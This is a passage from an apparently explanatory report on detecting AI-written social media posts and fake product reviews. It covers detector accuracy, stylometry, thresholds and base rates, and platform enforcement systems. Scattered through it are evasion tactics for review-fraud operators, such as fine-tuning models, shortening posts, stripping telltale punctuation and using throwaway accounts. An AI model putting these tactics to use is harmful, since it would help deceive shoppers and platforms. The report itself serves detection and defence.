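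Classifiers are weakest on writing unlike their training examples. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) measured this on social media posts. The researchers took 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and had two open models write replacements. Each model received a description of the real user and the discussion so far, and in half the cases it also received similar threads from the user's past. A classifier trained on these pairs reached an AUC of 0.97 on messages from users it had not seen, but only 0.71 on posts from real Twitter bots that had revealed themselves as bots. Another classifier's AUC fell from 0.999 on data like its training data to 0.62 on the bots' posts. Scores were much higher when the researchers judged accounts by all their posts together, which is a different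 task from judging a single post.

### Why short posts are hard

Each word adds a little evidence, so a short review or comment provides less than a longer text. In Fast-DetectGPT, the gap between log p(x) and μ is a sum over tokens, so it grows in proportion to the length L, while σ grows only with the square root of L. The score of a machine text therefore grows with the square root of its length.

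If machine texts of 400 tokens (about 300 words) score 3 on average and human texts score 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of the human texts and catches about 75 per cent of the machine texts. At 40 tokens (about 30 words), the machine average falls to 0.95. The same threshold still flags 1 per cent of the human texts but catches only about 8 per cent of the machine texts.

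The figures that Trokhymovych and colleagues report follow this pattern. The table gives AUC by the length of the post in characters.

| Detector | Under 50 | 50–150 | Over 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Classifier trained on similar posts | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Training made more difference than length here, but these were tests on the kind of data the classifier had trained on.

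*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that a detector with enough text can tell human and machine writing apart as long as they differ at all. In its experiments, performance rose from around 50 per cent to around 90 per cent as the texts got longer or more numerous. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* puts the length needed at around 500 words even when the difference is very small, and suggests joining several posts by one author when each is too short. Detectors need more text as machine writing gets closer to human writing. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves that they also need more sentences when a machine text contains more human-like passages. An operator can therefore make detection harder by writing shorter posts, using a model that imitates people better, or editing the output.

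### Tweets from fine-tuned models

Dawkins and colleagues tested eight detection methods on the tweets they had generated. They began with conditions that favour the detector, training a classifier on posts from the same model it would have to recognise and testing it on equal numbers of human and machine posts, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. They then tested detectors with no extra training, as a customer would find them. The table gives the accuracy for posts by GPT-4o.

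| How GPT-4o wrote the posts | Classifier trained on the same model | GPTZero | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a summary of a topic and stance | 99.9% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| As ten variations on a real tweet | 86.7% | 62.3% | 52.6% |
| From a summary, after fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets | 71.6% | 49.4% | 49.9% |

The classifier easily recognised posts written by ordinary GPT-4o, and GPTZero recognised them fairly easily. Showing the model a real tweet made its posts harder to recognise. Paraphrasing alone was not a good disguise, since the classifier identified tweets more easily when GPT-4o had paraphrased them three times than when it had paraphrased them once.

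Fine-tuning made the greatest difference to detection accuracy. GPTZero scored between 49 and 52 per cent on each of the eight fine-tuned models, about what a detector would score by labelling every post human. No other ready-made detector scored above 61 per cent. People were right only 61 per cent of the time on posts from the ordinary model, so their accuracy had less room to fall, and it dropped to 54 per cent on the fine-tuned posts.

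A platform that trains a classifier on posts from its own model can lose accuracy when the operator uses a different model, even a similar one. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama model, one on 800 tweets and the other on 2,000 from the same collection. A classifier trained on posts from the 800-tweet version recognised that version's posts with 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on posts from the 2,000-tweet version recognised them with 78 per cent accuracy. Classifiers trained on posts from unmodified models were 50 to 56 per cent accurate on posts from fine-tuned ones. To do better, a platform would need posts from the operator's own model, which it could get only from a campaign it had already found by other means.

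These models date from 2024, and the version of GPTZero tested is also out of date. Newer detectors may do better, but newer models can also be fine-tuned, and the method costs little. The study covers only short English posts from X, and Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on sites such as Reddit, where posts are longer.

### People and chatbots as judges of reviews

Product reviews are just as short. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, found that Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods averaged 30 words. They took 25 of these reviews and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more, prompting it to vary the length, use slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They asked 288 British adults to say which of the 50 were written by people.

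The participants were right 50.8 per cent of the time. They recognised 66 per cent of the human reviews but only 36 per cent of the machine-written ones. They were also overconfident, with an average confidence of 67 out of 100, and the more confident participants were no more accurate than the rest.

Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven leading models from early 2025. The models scored between 36 and 50 per cent and, on average, caught about 9 per cent of the machine-written reviews. Grok-3 labelled every review as human-written. The o1 model, which had written the machine-written half of the reviews, detected its own reviews once in 75 attempts.

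People and models made different mistakes. The more stars a human-written review gave, the more likely people were to judge it machine-written, which Meng and colleagues call a "scepticism bias". This bias helped people spot positive machine-written reviews but made them more likely to miss negative ones. It would benefit a firm that posts invented complaints about a rival.

The models tended to accept nearly everything as real, which the study calls a "veracity bias". They treated length and detail as signs of a human author, so they did better on long human reviews and worse on long machine-written ones. An operator could exploit this by prompting a language model for more detailed reviews.

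The exact percentages don't mean much, because the study used only 25 reviews of each kind and a single prompt to generate the machine-written ones. The human reviews came from a collection dated 2023, so paid writers or a model may have written a few of them. The finding that people do little better than chance is still credible, because it agrees with what Dawkins and colleagues found on tweets.

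The finding about models is out of date, at least for longer texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used the same simple instruction to ask 72 models who had written a document. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, also a judge in the review study, was right about who wrote the prose 55 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94 per cent of the time. On a much larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none.

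One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs, but the result does little to promote the company's product, because general-purpose models matched it. The documents averaged 751 words, about 25 times the length of the average review in the Amazon sample. It isn't known how well the same models would judge a 30-word review written by a model that had been told to include slang and spelling mistakes.

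### Tests of commercial detectors

The strongest evidence for detection on short texts comes from an independent test of commercial products. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote passages on the same topics and of similar length. Jabarian and Imas then ran Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source classifier on all the passages.

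The open-source classifier flagged at least 30 per cent of the human passages in every genre as machine-written, too many for it to be useful. Pangram made almost no errors on longer passages. The table shows Pangram's and GPTZero's results on reviews of fewer than 50 words, with ranges covering the four generating models.

| Reviews under 50 words | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Human Amazon reviews wrongly flagged | 3.0% | 1.9% |
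| Machine-written Amazon reviews missed | 1.5–13.4% | 0–1.5% |
| Human restaurant reviews wrongly flagged | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Machine-written restaurant reviews missed | 6.7–20% | 0–6.7% |

Pangram's results are remarkable for texts this short, but they rest on only about 160 human passages under 50 words across all genres, so one or two errors noticeably change the percentages. The averages also don't show differences between groups of writers.

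The choice of threshold matters more than the table shows. To compare detectors fairly, Jabarian and Imas gave each one the threshold that best separated human from machine text in each genre, and they chose those thresholds using the same passages they tested. For Pangram, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the best threshold was 0.008 for Amazon reviews and 0.002 for restaurant reviews. Some machine-written reviews therefore scored close to zero, and Pangram caught them only because the human reviews scored even lower.

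A platform that used an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would probably miss more machine-written reviews than one that used the tuned threshold. Pangram scored restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash only 0.80 higher on average than human ones. As most of its scores seem to lie near 0 or 1, this suggests that about a fifth of Gemini's reviews would have passed as human at 0.5, compared with 2 per cent at the tuned threshold.

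Strict limits on false positives affect some detectors much more than others. Jabarian and Imas considered a platform that allowed a false positive rate of at most 0.5 per cent across all genres. Pangram would still have missed less than 0.4 per cent of each model's texts. GPTZero would have missed all of them, because it gave its highest scores to about 0.7 per cent of human passages, and no threshold could exclude those passages without also excluding the machine text.

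StealthGPT is a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. After it rewrote the machine-written passages, GPTZero missed roughly two-thirds of the Amazon reviews, while Pangram missed 2.5 to 5 per cent, so ordinary paraphrasing tools do not necessarily defeat a good classifier.

Later tests mostly gave similar results on plainly prompted text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, including Reddit posts. But the human texts came from a public benchmark, so the companies may have seen them before. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors at fixed thresholds and ranked Pangram first, with an overall score of 0.98. GPTZero scored 0.91 and Originality.ai 0.90.

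Epoch AI tested whether three commercial detectors could recognise machine-written text that imitates a real author. It gave three 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five passages by an author and asked each for a new piece in the same style. Each model also wrote on the same topic from a plain prompt. All passages were about 500 words long. The detectors missed at most 1 per cent of the texts written from plain prompts. Among the imitations, Pangram missed 10 per cent, GPTZero 11 per cent and Originality.ai 18 per cent. Most of the misses were in scientific writing. On blog posts, the genre closest to social media, Pangram missed 4 per cent and Originality.ai 19 per cent.

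### Why the results differ

Dawkins and colleagues found detectors no better than guessing, while Jabarian and Imas found one that was nearly perfect on reviews of under 50 words. The studies differ mainly in how the models produced the text. Both used short texts, so length doesn't explain the conflict. They don't disagree about plain prompts either, since GPTZero was 94.5 per cent accurate on tweets from ordinary GPT-4o.

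| Text | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews under 50 words, plain prompt | Pangram, 2025 | caught 98.5–100% |
| 500-word passages, plain prompt | Pangram, 2026 | caught 100% |
| 500-word passages imitating an author | Pangram, 2026 | caught 90% |
| Fiction from fine-tuned models | Pangram, 2025 | caught 3% |
| Tweets from fine-tuned models | GPTZero, earlier version | 49–52% accuracy |

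In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the fiction that models wrote from prompts and examples, but only 3 per cent of the fiction from fine-tuned models. The failure on tweets is therefore hard to blame entirely on their length or on GPTZero, since Pangram, which did so well on short reviews, also failed once the models were fine-tuned.

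The classifiers probably mostly recognise the style that developers train into chatbots, with its tidy phrasing and stock expressions. A prompt can hide some of that style, but fine-tuning replaces much of it with the style of the new examples. The study of fiction supports this explanation, because clichés and similar traits helped to explain why expert readers disliked detectable text before fine-tuning, but not afterwards.

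Statistical detectors can also fail on short posts. Binoculars was only 57 per cent accurate on tweets that ordinary GPT-4o wrote from a plain prompt. A platform with short posts therefore has good reason to prefer a trained classifier and to set the threshold using its own posts rather than accept the default.

None of these studies tested a 2026 detector on short posts from a fine-tuned 2026 model, which is the most important case for detecting a careful campaign. The existing evidence suggests that the detector would do badly. It would do much better against operators who send plain prompts to a popular chatbot. Some operators do work this way. Those behind the PromptPasta network left a model's error message in a post, so they probably had not fine-tuned the model.

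### What a correct verdict leaves open

"Written by AI" has no agreed meaning. Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, and the lightest edits in one of their collections changed only about 2 per cent of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. The two can therefore classify the same polished review differently without either making a mistake.

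It might help to ask who supplied the ideas as well as who wrote the prose. Desai and colleagues had models judge the two separately, and Claude Fable 5.2 correctly recognised human ideas in AI prose 99 per cent of the time. An honest complaint about a leaking lid that a customer tidied up with an AI tool would fall into this category. But so might a complaint from a seller who invented the leak and had a model write it up, because the idea is still a person's.

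Suppose a site has a detector that is never wrong about whether AI was used to write a review. Of 1,000 new reviews, 100 come from a campaign that writes everything with a model, and 900 come from real customers, a fifth of whom used AI to improve their wording. The detector flags 280 reviews, and 180 of them are honest. If the campaign's operator pays people to write the 100 fakes instead, the detector flags only the 180 honest ones.

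## Writing style across an account's posts

Whether a model or a few hired writers produced those 100 fakes, few authors wrote under many names. Authors carry habits from one text to the next, and stylometry identifies authors by these habits. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) describes two criminal cases in which the offender sent text messages posing as the victim and tried to copy the victim's style.

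*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) lists function words, sentence structure and character n-grams as the classical clues. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", are words people need whatever their subject and rarely think about. Character n-grams are short runs of characters, which capture both spelling and punctuation. For example, someone who types "didnt" and "!!" produces runs that a tidier writer would not.

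Newer methods use a style embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Developers train it on posts with known authors so that posts by the same person get similar numbers even if their subjects differ. LUAR, which was trained on Reddit posts, is a common choice. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested what LUAR responds to by shuffling the words of each text. LUAR's accuracy at identifying the author fell from 71 to 20.5 per cent, while that of an ordinary embedding, which groups texts by meaning, fell only from 38.5 to 36 per cent.

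Stylometry can help show whether a model writes one account's posts. It can also help show whether many accounts share an author or a model, which is stronger evidence of astroturfing.

### Scoring accounts instead of posts

Trokhymovych and colleagues designed their imitations of Reddit and Telegram users for the first of these tasks. A model described each user from up to ten of their past conversations, noting the languages they used and the topics they liked and disliked. The imitations were about as long as the real messages. To keep a classifier from relying on long dashes and curly quotation marks, the researchers replaced them unless the user had a habit of typing them. They produced 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages.

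They then applied the classifiers to Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter bots and human accounts. To score an account, they averaged the scores of its posts. The table gives the AUC for single posts and for whole accounts.

| Detector | One post | Whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on other AI text | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Classifier using hand-picked features of language | 0.60 | 0.91 |
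| Neural classifier (XLM-RoBERTa) | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Neural classifier (mBERT) | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The last three rows are classifiers trained on the imitations. Every detector did better on accounts than on single posts. The best one was only weakly informative about a single post but reached an AUC of 0.989 for an account, and about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account.

Besides length, the size of the model affected how hard an imitation was to recognise. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier scored 0.978 on messages from a small model and 0.961 on messages from one with 235 billion parameters, while Binoculars' score fell from 0.73 to 0.61. Giving the model similar threads from the user's past lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.986 to 0.953. Its AUC was at least 0.93 in 16 of the 17 languages, but only 0.73 in Chinese.

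### How easy the Fox8 bots were

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found a botnet by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when it refused a request. Most of the accounts that posted it belonged to people talking about ChatGPT, but some of the suspicious ones kept linking to the same three dubious news sites. A search for those links found 1,140 accounts, mostly promoting cryptocurrencies. Botometer, a widely used tool that scores accounts on more than 1,000 traits, recognised almost none of them as bots because their profiles looked ordinary.

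For comparison, Yang and Menczer took 1,140 human accounts from older research collections. The tweets were written years before ChatGPT, so it is very unlikely that any came from a chatbot. But the humans were not a matched sample of cryptocurrency enthusiasts from 2023, so a classifier that gives high scores to promotional writing would do well on Fox8-23 even if it couldn't recognize machine-written text. Schoch and colleagues' objection to comparing campaign accounts with parliamentarians also applies here, though less strongly.

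Trokhymovych and colleagues caution that the Fox8-23 bots date from before AI writing reached its present quality, and that researchers could find them only because the bots had revealed themselves. They expect that detectors with good scores on Fox8-23 may struggle badly against more advanced bots. They also point out that some of the supposedly human Telegram messages in their training data may be automated, and they oppose automatic bans based on their classifiers.

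Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, also report cleanly separating model-driven bots from real accounts in Twitter data. Their test measures how closely each user's language is associated with chosen lists of words. The data contained equal numbers of bots and humans, so the result has the same limits as a guide to a real platform.

### What twenty posts are worth

A simple calculation shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose that the scores of human posts and machine posts both follow bell curves of the same width. The separation d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and

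AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.82, so the two curves overlap heavily.

Averaging the scores of n posts doesn't change the distance between the curves. If the posts are independent, it narrows each curve by a factor of √n, so d′ grows by the same factor.

| Posts averaged | d′ | AUC if posts are independent |
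|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.995 |

The measured AUC at 20 posts was about 0.97, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.7. Twenty posts by one account therefore provided only about as much evidence as ten independent posts. Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, which may explain part of the shortfall, but the main reason is probably that posts by one account resemble one another. They resemble one another because the same person or prompt produced them, often on the same subject.

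If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two posts by one account, the separation after n posts is

d′ₙ = d′ √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

A correlation ρ of only 0.05 between an account's posts is enough to bring 20 posts down to the measured level. With that correlation, the account's posts can never be worth more than about 20 independent posts (1/ρ), however many it publishes.

Averaging scores across posts protects honest users from an occasional high score, but not from consistently high ones. A customer who writes one stiff review is safe from a false flag once the site has scored ten of their others. A customer who always writes stiffly, perhaps because they learned English from business letters, gets a high score on every post, so more posts increase the detector's confidence in the wrong result.

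Several posts are much better evidence of machine writing than one. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found that even machine text designed to evade detectors became distinguishable from human text again when they examined enough samples together.

### Linking accounts by style

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. Gupta and Ishihara tested it on 2,144 Amazon reviewers, using reviews of different products so that the reviews could not be matched by subject. The distance between two reviews, measured with LUAR, averaged 0.20 when the same person wrote both and 0.37 when different people did. The AUC was 0.96, and a cut-off of 0.26 separated the two groups best.

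Such a method could expose a hired writer who posts under fifty names, but the reviews in this collection are about 700 words long, while the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues studied averaged 30. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.76 for comparing single blog posts, which averaged 207 words, and 0.96 for comparing sets of five.

Verification also becomes less useful when the hired writer runs each review through an AI assistant. Malik and Awan had a small open model rewrite blog posts "for clarity and professionalism". LUAR picked the right author from 50 candidates 81.5 per cent of the time before the rewriting and 15 per cent afterwards. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini or Gemini gave similar results. In a group of 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but with rewritten posts the success rate levelled off at around 50 per cent even as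 more were added. Asking the assistant to preserve the writer's voice helped little, but having it correct only grammar and spelling did much less damage.

### Whether personas hide the model

When an operator has a model write everything, all the accounts may share the model's habits. To avoid this, the operator can tell the model to be a retired nurse in one account and a student in another, but most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that such personas change what the model writes about more than how it writes.

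Sawant asked an open model, Qwen 3, to write blog posts in the style of 50 real bloggers. Depending on the method, the model received five sample posts, a written profile of the blogger's style, or sample posts with measurements such as average sentence length. Sawant then used LUAR to compare sets of five posts, where a higher score means a more similar style.

| Texts compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
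| Two sets by the same blogger | 0.76 |
| Sets by two different bloggers | 0.63 |
| The model's imitations and the blogger it imitated | 0.49–0.51 |
| Imitations of two different bloggers | 0.86 |
| Two sets of imitations of the same blogger | 0.93 |

The imitations resembled their targets less than two random bloggers resemble each other. More importantly for detection, imitations of two different people were more alike than two sets of posts by one real person. The instructions still had an effect, because LUAR identified which blogger the model was imitating with an AUC of 0.92 when it compared imitations only with one another.

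Gupta and Ishihara tested six commercial and open models on product reviews, the most relevant genre here. They picked the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, showed each model three reviews by one reviewer at a time, and asked it to imitate that reviewer in a review of a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the real reviews was below the 0.26 cut-off.

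| Model | Imitations that passed as the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's success came largely from copying. With each kind of prompt, its reviews contained about 700 sentences copied verbatim from the samples, compared with 58 repeated sentences in the reviewers' own writing. An operator who relied on this would reintroduce the copied text that older detectors were built to find.

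A classifier could also tell which of the six models, or a human, had written a review. It was right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing, and it recognised human reviews more than 95 per cent of the time. The most informative words included "I've", "it's" and "don't", each listed twice, probably because the classifier treated curly and straight apostrophes as different characters. An operator could remove that clue with a single search-and-replace. Other clues were word choices, such as "great", which humans used far more distinctively than most of the models.

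Studies of other kinds of writing provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared encyclopedia articles that one model wrote under different political personas. The articles shared few three-word sequences, but their function-word frequencies had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. Part of this similarity must come from the genre, since encyclopedia articles use function words in similar ways whoever writes them. In *Synonymix* (2026), a model invented life stories with different facts, but several characters' stories mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor". *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given sample texts still struggled to imitate ordinary people's writing, especially informal writing.

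However, *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) found that personas of simulated customers were easier to tell apart, for most of the models tested, when they were described by how often they should use particular features of style instead of with general labels. This did not necessarily make them sound natural. Gupta and Ishihara also cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose more deliberate attacks with open models passed as the target author in up to 78 per cent of cases. None of the persona experiments used fine-tuning, which defeated the detectors of single posts and would presumably also weaken the habits a model's personas share. The persona results are therefore a good guide to operators who only write prompts.

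### When honest people share an assistant

A shared style proves a shared operator only if honest people don't also write that way, but people use the same assistants to write fake reviews and to polish genuine ones. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of texts in which their own voice mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Editing made the drafts more personal, but LUAR still placed each person's edited text closer to other people's edited texts than to what that person had written without help. The participants nevertheless judged the edited texts to be as true to their own style as the unaided ones.

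These people were trying hard to sound like themselves, so a customer who accepts an assistant's first version of a kettle review will probably keep even less of their own style. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) cites a finding that AI rewriting reduces the variance in the complexity of people's writing by 21 to 50 per cent.

Suppose that 1,000 honest reviewers on a site use one popular assistant, and an operator runs 50 accounts through the same one. A detector that recognized the assistant's style perfectly would link all 1,050 accounts, which make 550,725 pairs. Only 1,225 of those pairs, about one in 450, would join two of the operator's accounts, because the detector would group everyone who used the assistant.

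The link is more informative where few ordinary people write with that model, or where something else already connects the accounts, such as the products they reviewed. It has no value in a setting like TeleTwin's simulation, where models also wrote the ordinary posts. A platform could allow for this by checking whether a group of accounts is more alike than other users of the same assistant, rather than people in general. Sawant's figures suggest this may work, since imitations of one blogger were more similar than imitations of two different bloggers, but the difference is small and based on sets of five posts.

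### Accounts that post once or twice

Pooling helps only when an account has several posts. If an operator uses each account once, the site is limited to the first row of the pooling table, with an AUC of about 0.72. Such an account has no earlier posts to compare its style with and too little text for authorship verification, and it doesn't stand out because many honest reviewers also post only once.

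There is little published evidence on accounts with few posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues imitated only people who had taken part in at least 15 discussions, and the average Fox8 bot had about 150 tweets. Yang and Menczer tested their method in the field, and it failed mainly on accounts with little text. It averaged the scores that OpenAI's detector, since withdrawn, gave to an account's tweets. On the balanced Fox8 data, the best threshold gave an F-measure of 0.84. On 1,986 random Twitter accounts, the same threshold flagged 815, or 41 per cent. The researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the words "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60, against a threshold of 52.7.

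A site could prevent most of these errors by requiring a minimum number of posts before it scores an account. But that would exempt every throwaway account, and such accounts post a large share of fake reviews.

Another option is to pool posts from different accounts. A site might compare the average score of the 20 newest reviews of one kettle with the average for reviews of similar kettles. If all 20 came from a campaign and were independent, the AUC would be about 0.995, just as for one account with 20 posts. If only half came from the campaign, the distance between the averages would halve and the AUC would fall to 0.90, the same as for five posts by one account. This works without any account history, but it can show only that something is wrong with the kettle's reviews as a group, not which ten to remove.

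## From a suspicion score to a removal

A site that suspects ten of a kettle's twenty newest reviews still has to decide what to do with all twenty. A detector supplies only a score, and acting on it will sometimes harm honest customers. How often this happens depends on the detector and, at least as much, on how common fakes are.

### Why a good detector can flag mostly genuine posts

Suppose a site runs a detector with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent on a million reviews.

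| Share of reviews that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine reviews flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 99,000 | 8,900 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The number of wrongly flagged reviews barely changes from row to row, but the number of fakes falls. A formula for the odds makes the calculation quick:

odds that a flagged review is fake = odds that any review is fake × recall / false positive rate

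Here the last fraction is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that a review is fake by 90. If one review in a hundred is fake, the odds go from 1:99 to 90:99, so a flagged review is slightly more likely to be genuine than fake. When fewer than about 1.1 per cent of reviews are fake, most flagged reviews are genuine.

A site therefore can't work out its precision from a laboratory test alone. It also needs the share of fakes among its own reviews, which it can estimate only by investigating a sample. That share also varies by product. A new charger from an unknown seller probably attracts a higher proportion of fakes than a bestselling novel does, so a flagged review of the charger is more likely to be fake.

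### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold improves precision and lowers recall. The next table assumes that 1 per cent of the million reviews are fake and that the scores of fake and genuine reviews follow bell curves of the same width. The second row shows the detector from the first table.

| False positive rate | Recall | Fakes flagged | Genuine reviews flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
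| 5% | 97.5% | 9,750 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1% | 90% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7,000 | 990 | 88% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 4,600 | 99 | 98% |

Real detectors may not allow the strictest settings, as GPTZero's results in Jabarian and Imas's test showed.

The right row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a flagged review is fake, a the harm from removing a genuine review, and b the harm from leaving a fake one up. Removal does less harm on average if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, that is, if p is greater than a/(a + b). A site that considers removing a genuine review nine times as bad as leaving a fake one up should remove a review only if it is at least 90 per cent sure the review is fake.

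### Responses short of removal

A milder response does less harm when it is wrong, so a site can use it at a lower threshold.

| Response | Cost to a genuine poster | Effect on an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the post lower, or leaving it out of the average rating | Fewer readers, often without the poster knowing | Lost reach, with few clues about what gave the post away |
| Challenging the account, for instance with a phone check or a request for proof of purchase | A few minutes, though some people will give up | An extra cost for every account |
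| Putting a warning label on the post or the product page | Lost credibility, and perhaps lost sales for the seller | Lost credibility, and a clear sign that the site has noticed |
| Holding the post for a human reviewer | A delay | Depends on what the reviewer can see |

Ranking a review lower without notice keeps the operator from knowing it was caught, but it also means an honest customer doesn't know there is a decision to appeal. Labels on product pages also need care, because a firm could buy obviously fake praise for a rival to get the rival labelled.

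Of these responses, only a challenge also produces new evidence. Most honest buyers can find an order number, but an operator with five hundred accounts needs a separate one for each account.

People who check flagged reviews need to see the account's history, its purchases and its links to other accounts, as well as the text. Suppose the site removes reviews automatically at the strictest threshold in the table and sends people everything else that the 1 per cent threshold flags. They would receive about 14,200 reviews, of which 4,400 are fake, and at a minute each they would need almost 240 hours. If they saw only the text, they would do little better than chance, as Meng and colleagues' participants did.

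### Combining signals

Adding a second detector can help a great deal or not at all. Suppose 1 per cent of the million reviews are fake, and the site acts only when two detectors both flag a review. Each detector has 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate.

| How the detectors' mistakes overlap | Fakes flagged by both | Genuine reviews flagged by both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
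| Not related at all | 8,100 | 99 | 99% |
| The second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 8,100 | 4,950 | 62% |
| The two always agree | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, each flag multiplies the odds by 90, so two flags multiply them by 8,100. If the second detector always agrees with the first, its flag adds nothing. Most real pairs fall between these cases. Two classifiers that both respond to stiff, formal prose will tend to flag the same honest people, so their agreement does not confirm that a flag is correct.

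He and colleagues' results on Amazon products show how much detection signals can overlap. If shared reviewers, ratings and timing, and review wording were independent signals, the bell-curve formula would predict a combined AUC of about 0.98, but the measured AUC was 0.93. The overlap is unsurprising, since a seller who buys a batch of reviews changes the ratings, timing and wording at once.

A classifier trained on all the signals together can learn to discount the overlap between them, but only if it has reliable labels. Without labels, the safest approach is to combine signals that fail for different reasons.

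### Signals that only the platform sees

Platforms hold several signals that have nothing to do with the text, so a better language model leaves them unchanged:

- The device. A phone or browser has a recognisable combination of settings, and fifty customers rarely share one handset.
- The network address, which is stronger evidence on a home connection than on a campus or a mobile network, where thousands of honest people may share one.
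- Payment details, such as a card or delivery address that many accounts have in common.
- The sign-up pattern, including accounts that someone opened seconds apart or tied to the same recovery address.

Outsiders see only traces of this, such as the batches of creation dates that Alethea found in the PromptPasta network. An operator can disguise all four by renting home internet connections, buying used phones and spreading out the sign-ups, but must pay for each account, and cheaper text does not reduce that cost.

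These signals are weakest against the real customers that review brokers hire, because those customers use their own phones, homes and cards. The refund that would expose them goes through PayPal, where Amazon can't see it.

### Google's system for terminating clusters of channels

Google researchers have described a system that puts the platform's private signals first. Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, explain how it finds groups of video channels that mass-produce AI-generated spam. It works in five steps:

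1. Software groups channels that one person or script probably controls. It uses the platform's own signals, which the paper describes only in general terms, such as patterns in the use of programming interfaces and the timing of events.
2. A classifier looks for synthetic content. A cluster goes forward only if the link between its channels is strong and they also carry similar material that the classifier has tagged as synthetic.
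3. A model condenses the video frames, sound and transcripts into a short written summary. It also considers how fast the channel uploads and how soon its first upload came.
4. A language model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the summary and scores the channel. The researchers adapt it with a small trainable add-on instead of retraining the whole model, so they can update it quickly when a new video generator appears.
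5. A score above a high threshold leads to automatic enforcement, and a clear pass leads to automatic approval. Human experts judge the cases in between.

Grouping first saves computing, because the system doesn't have to scan every video separately, and it can raise the base rate of abuse. If clustering produced a pool in which half the channels were abusive, a detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate would have a precision of about 99 per cent, compared with 48 per cent in a pool where one in a hundred was abusive.

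The paper reports how the final classifier performed on several kinds of content:

| Content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Enforce | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approve | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Enforce | 95% | 68% |
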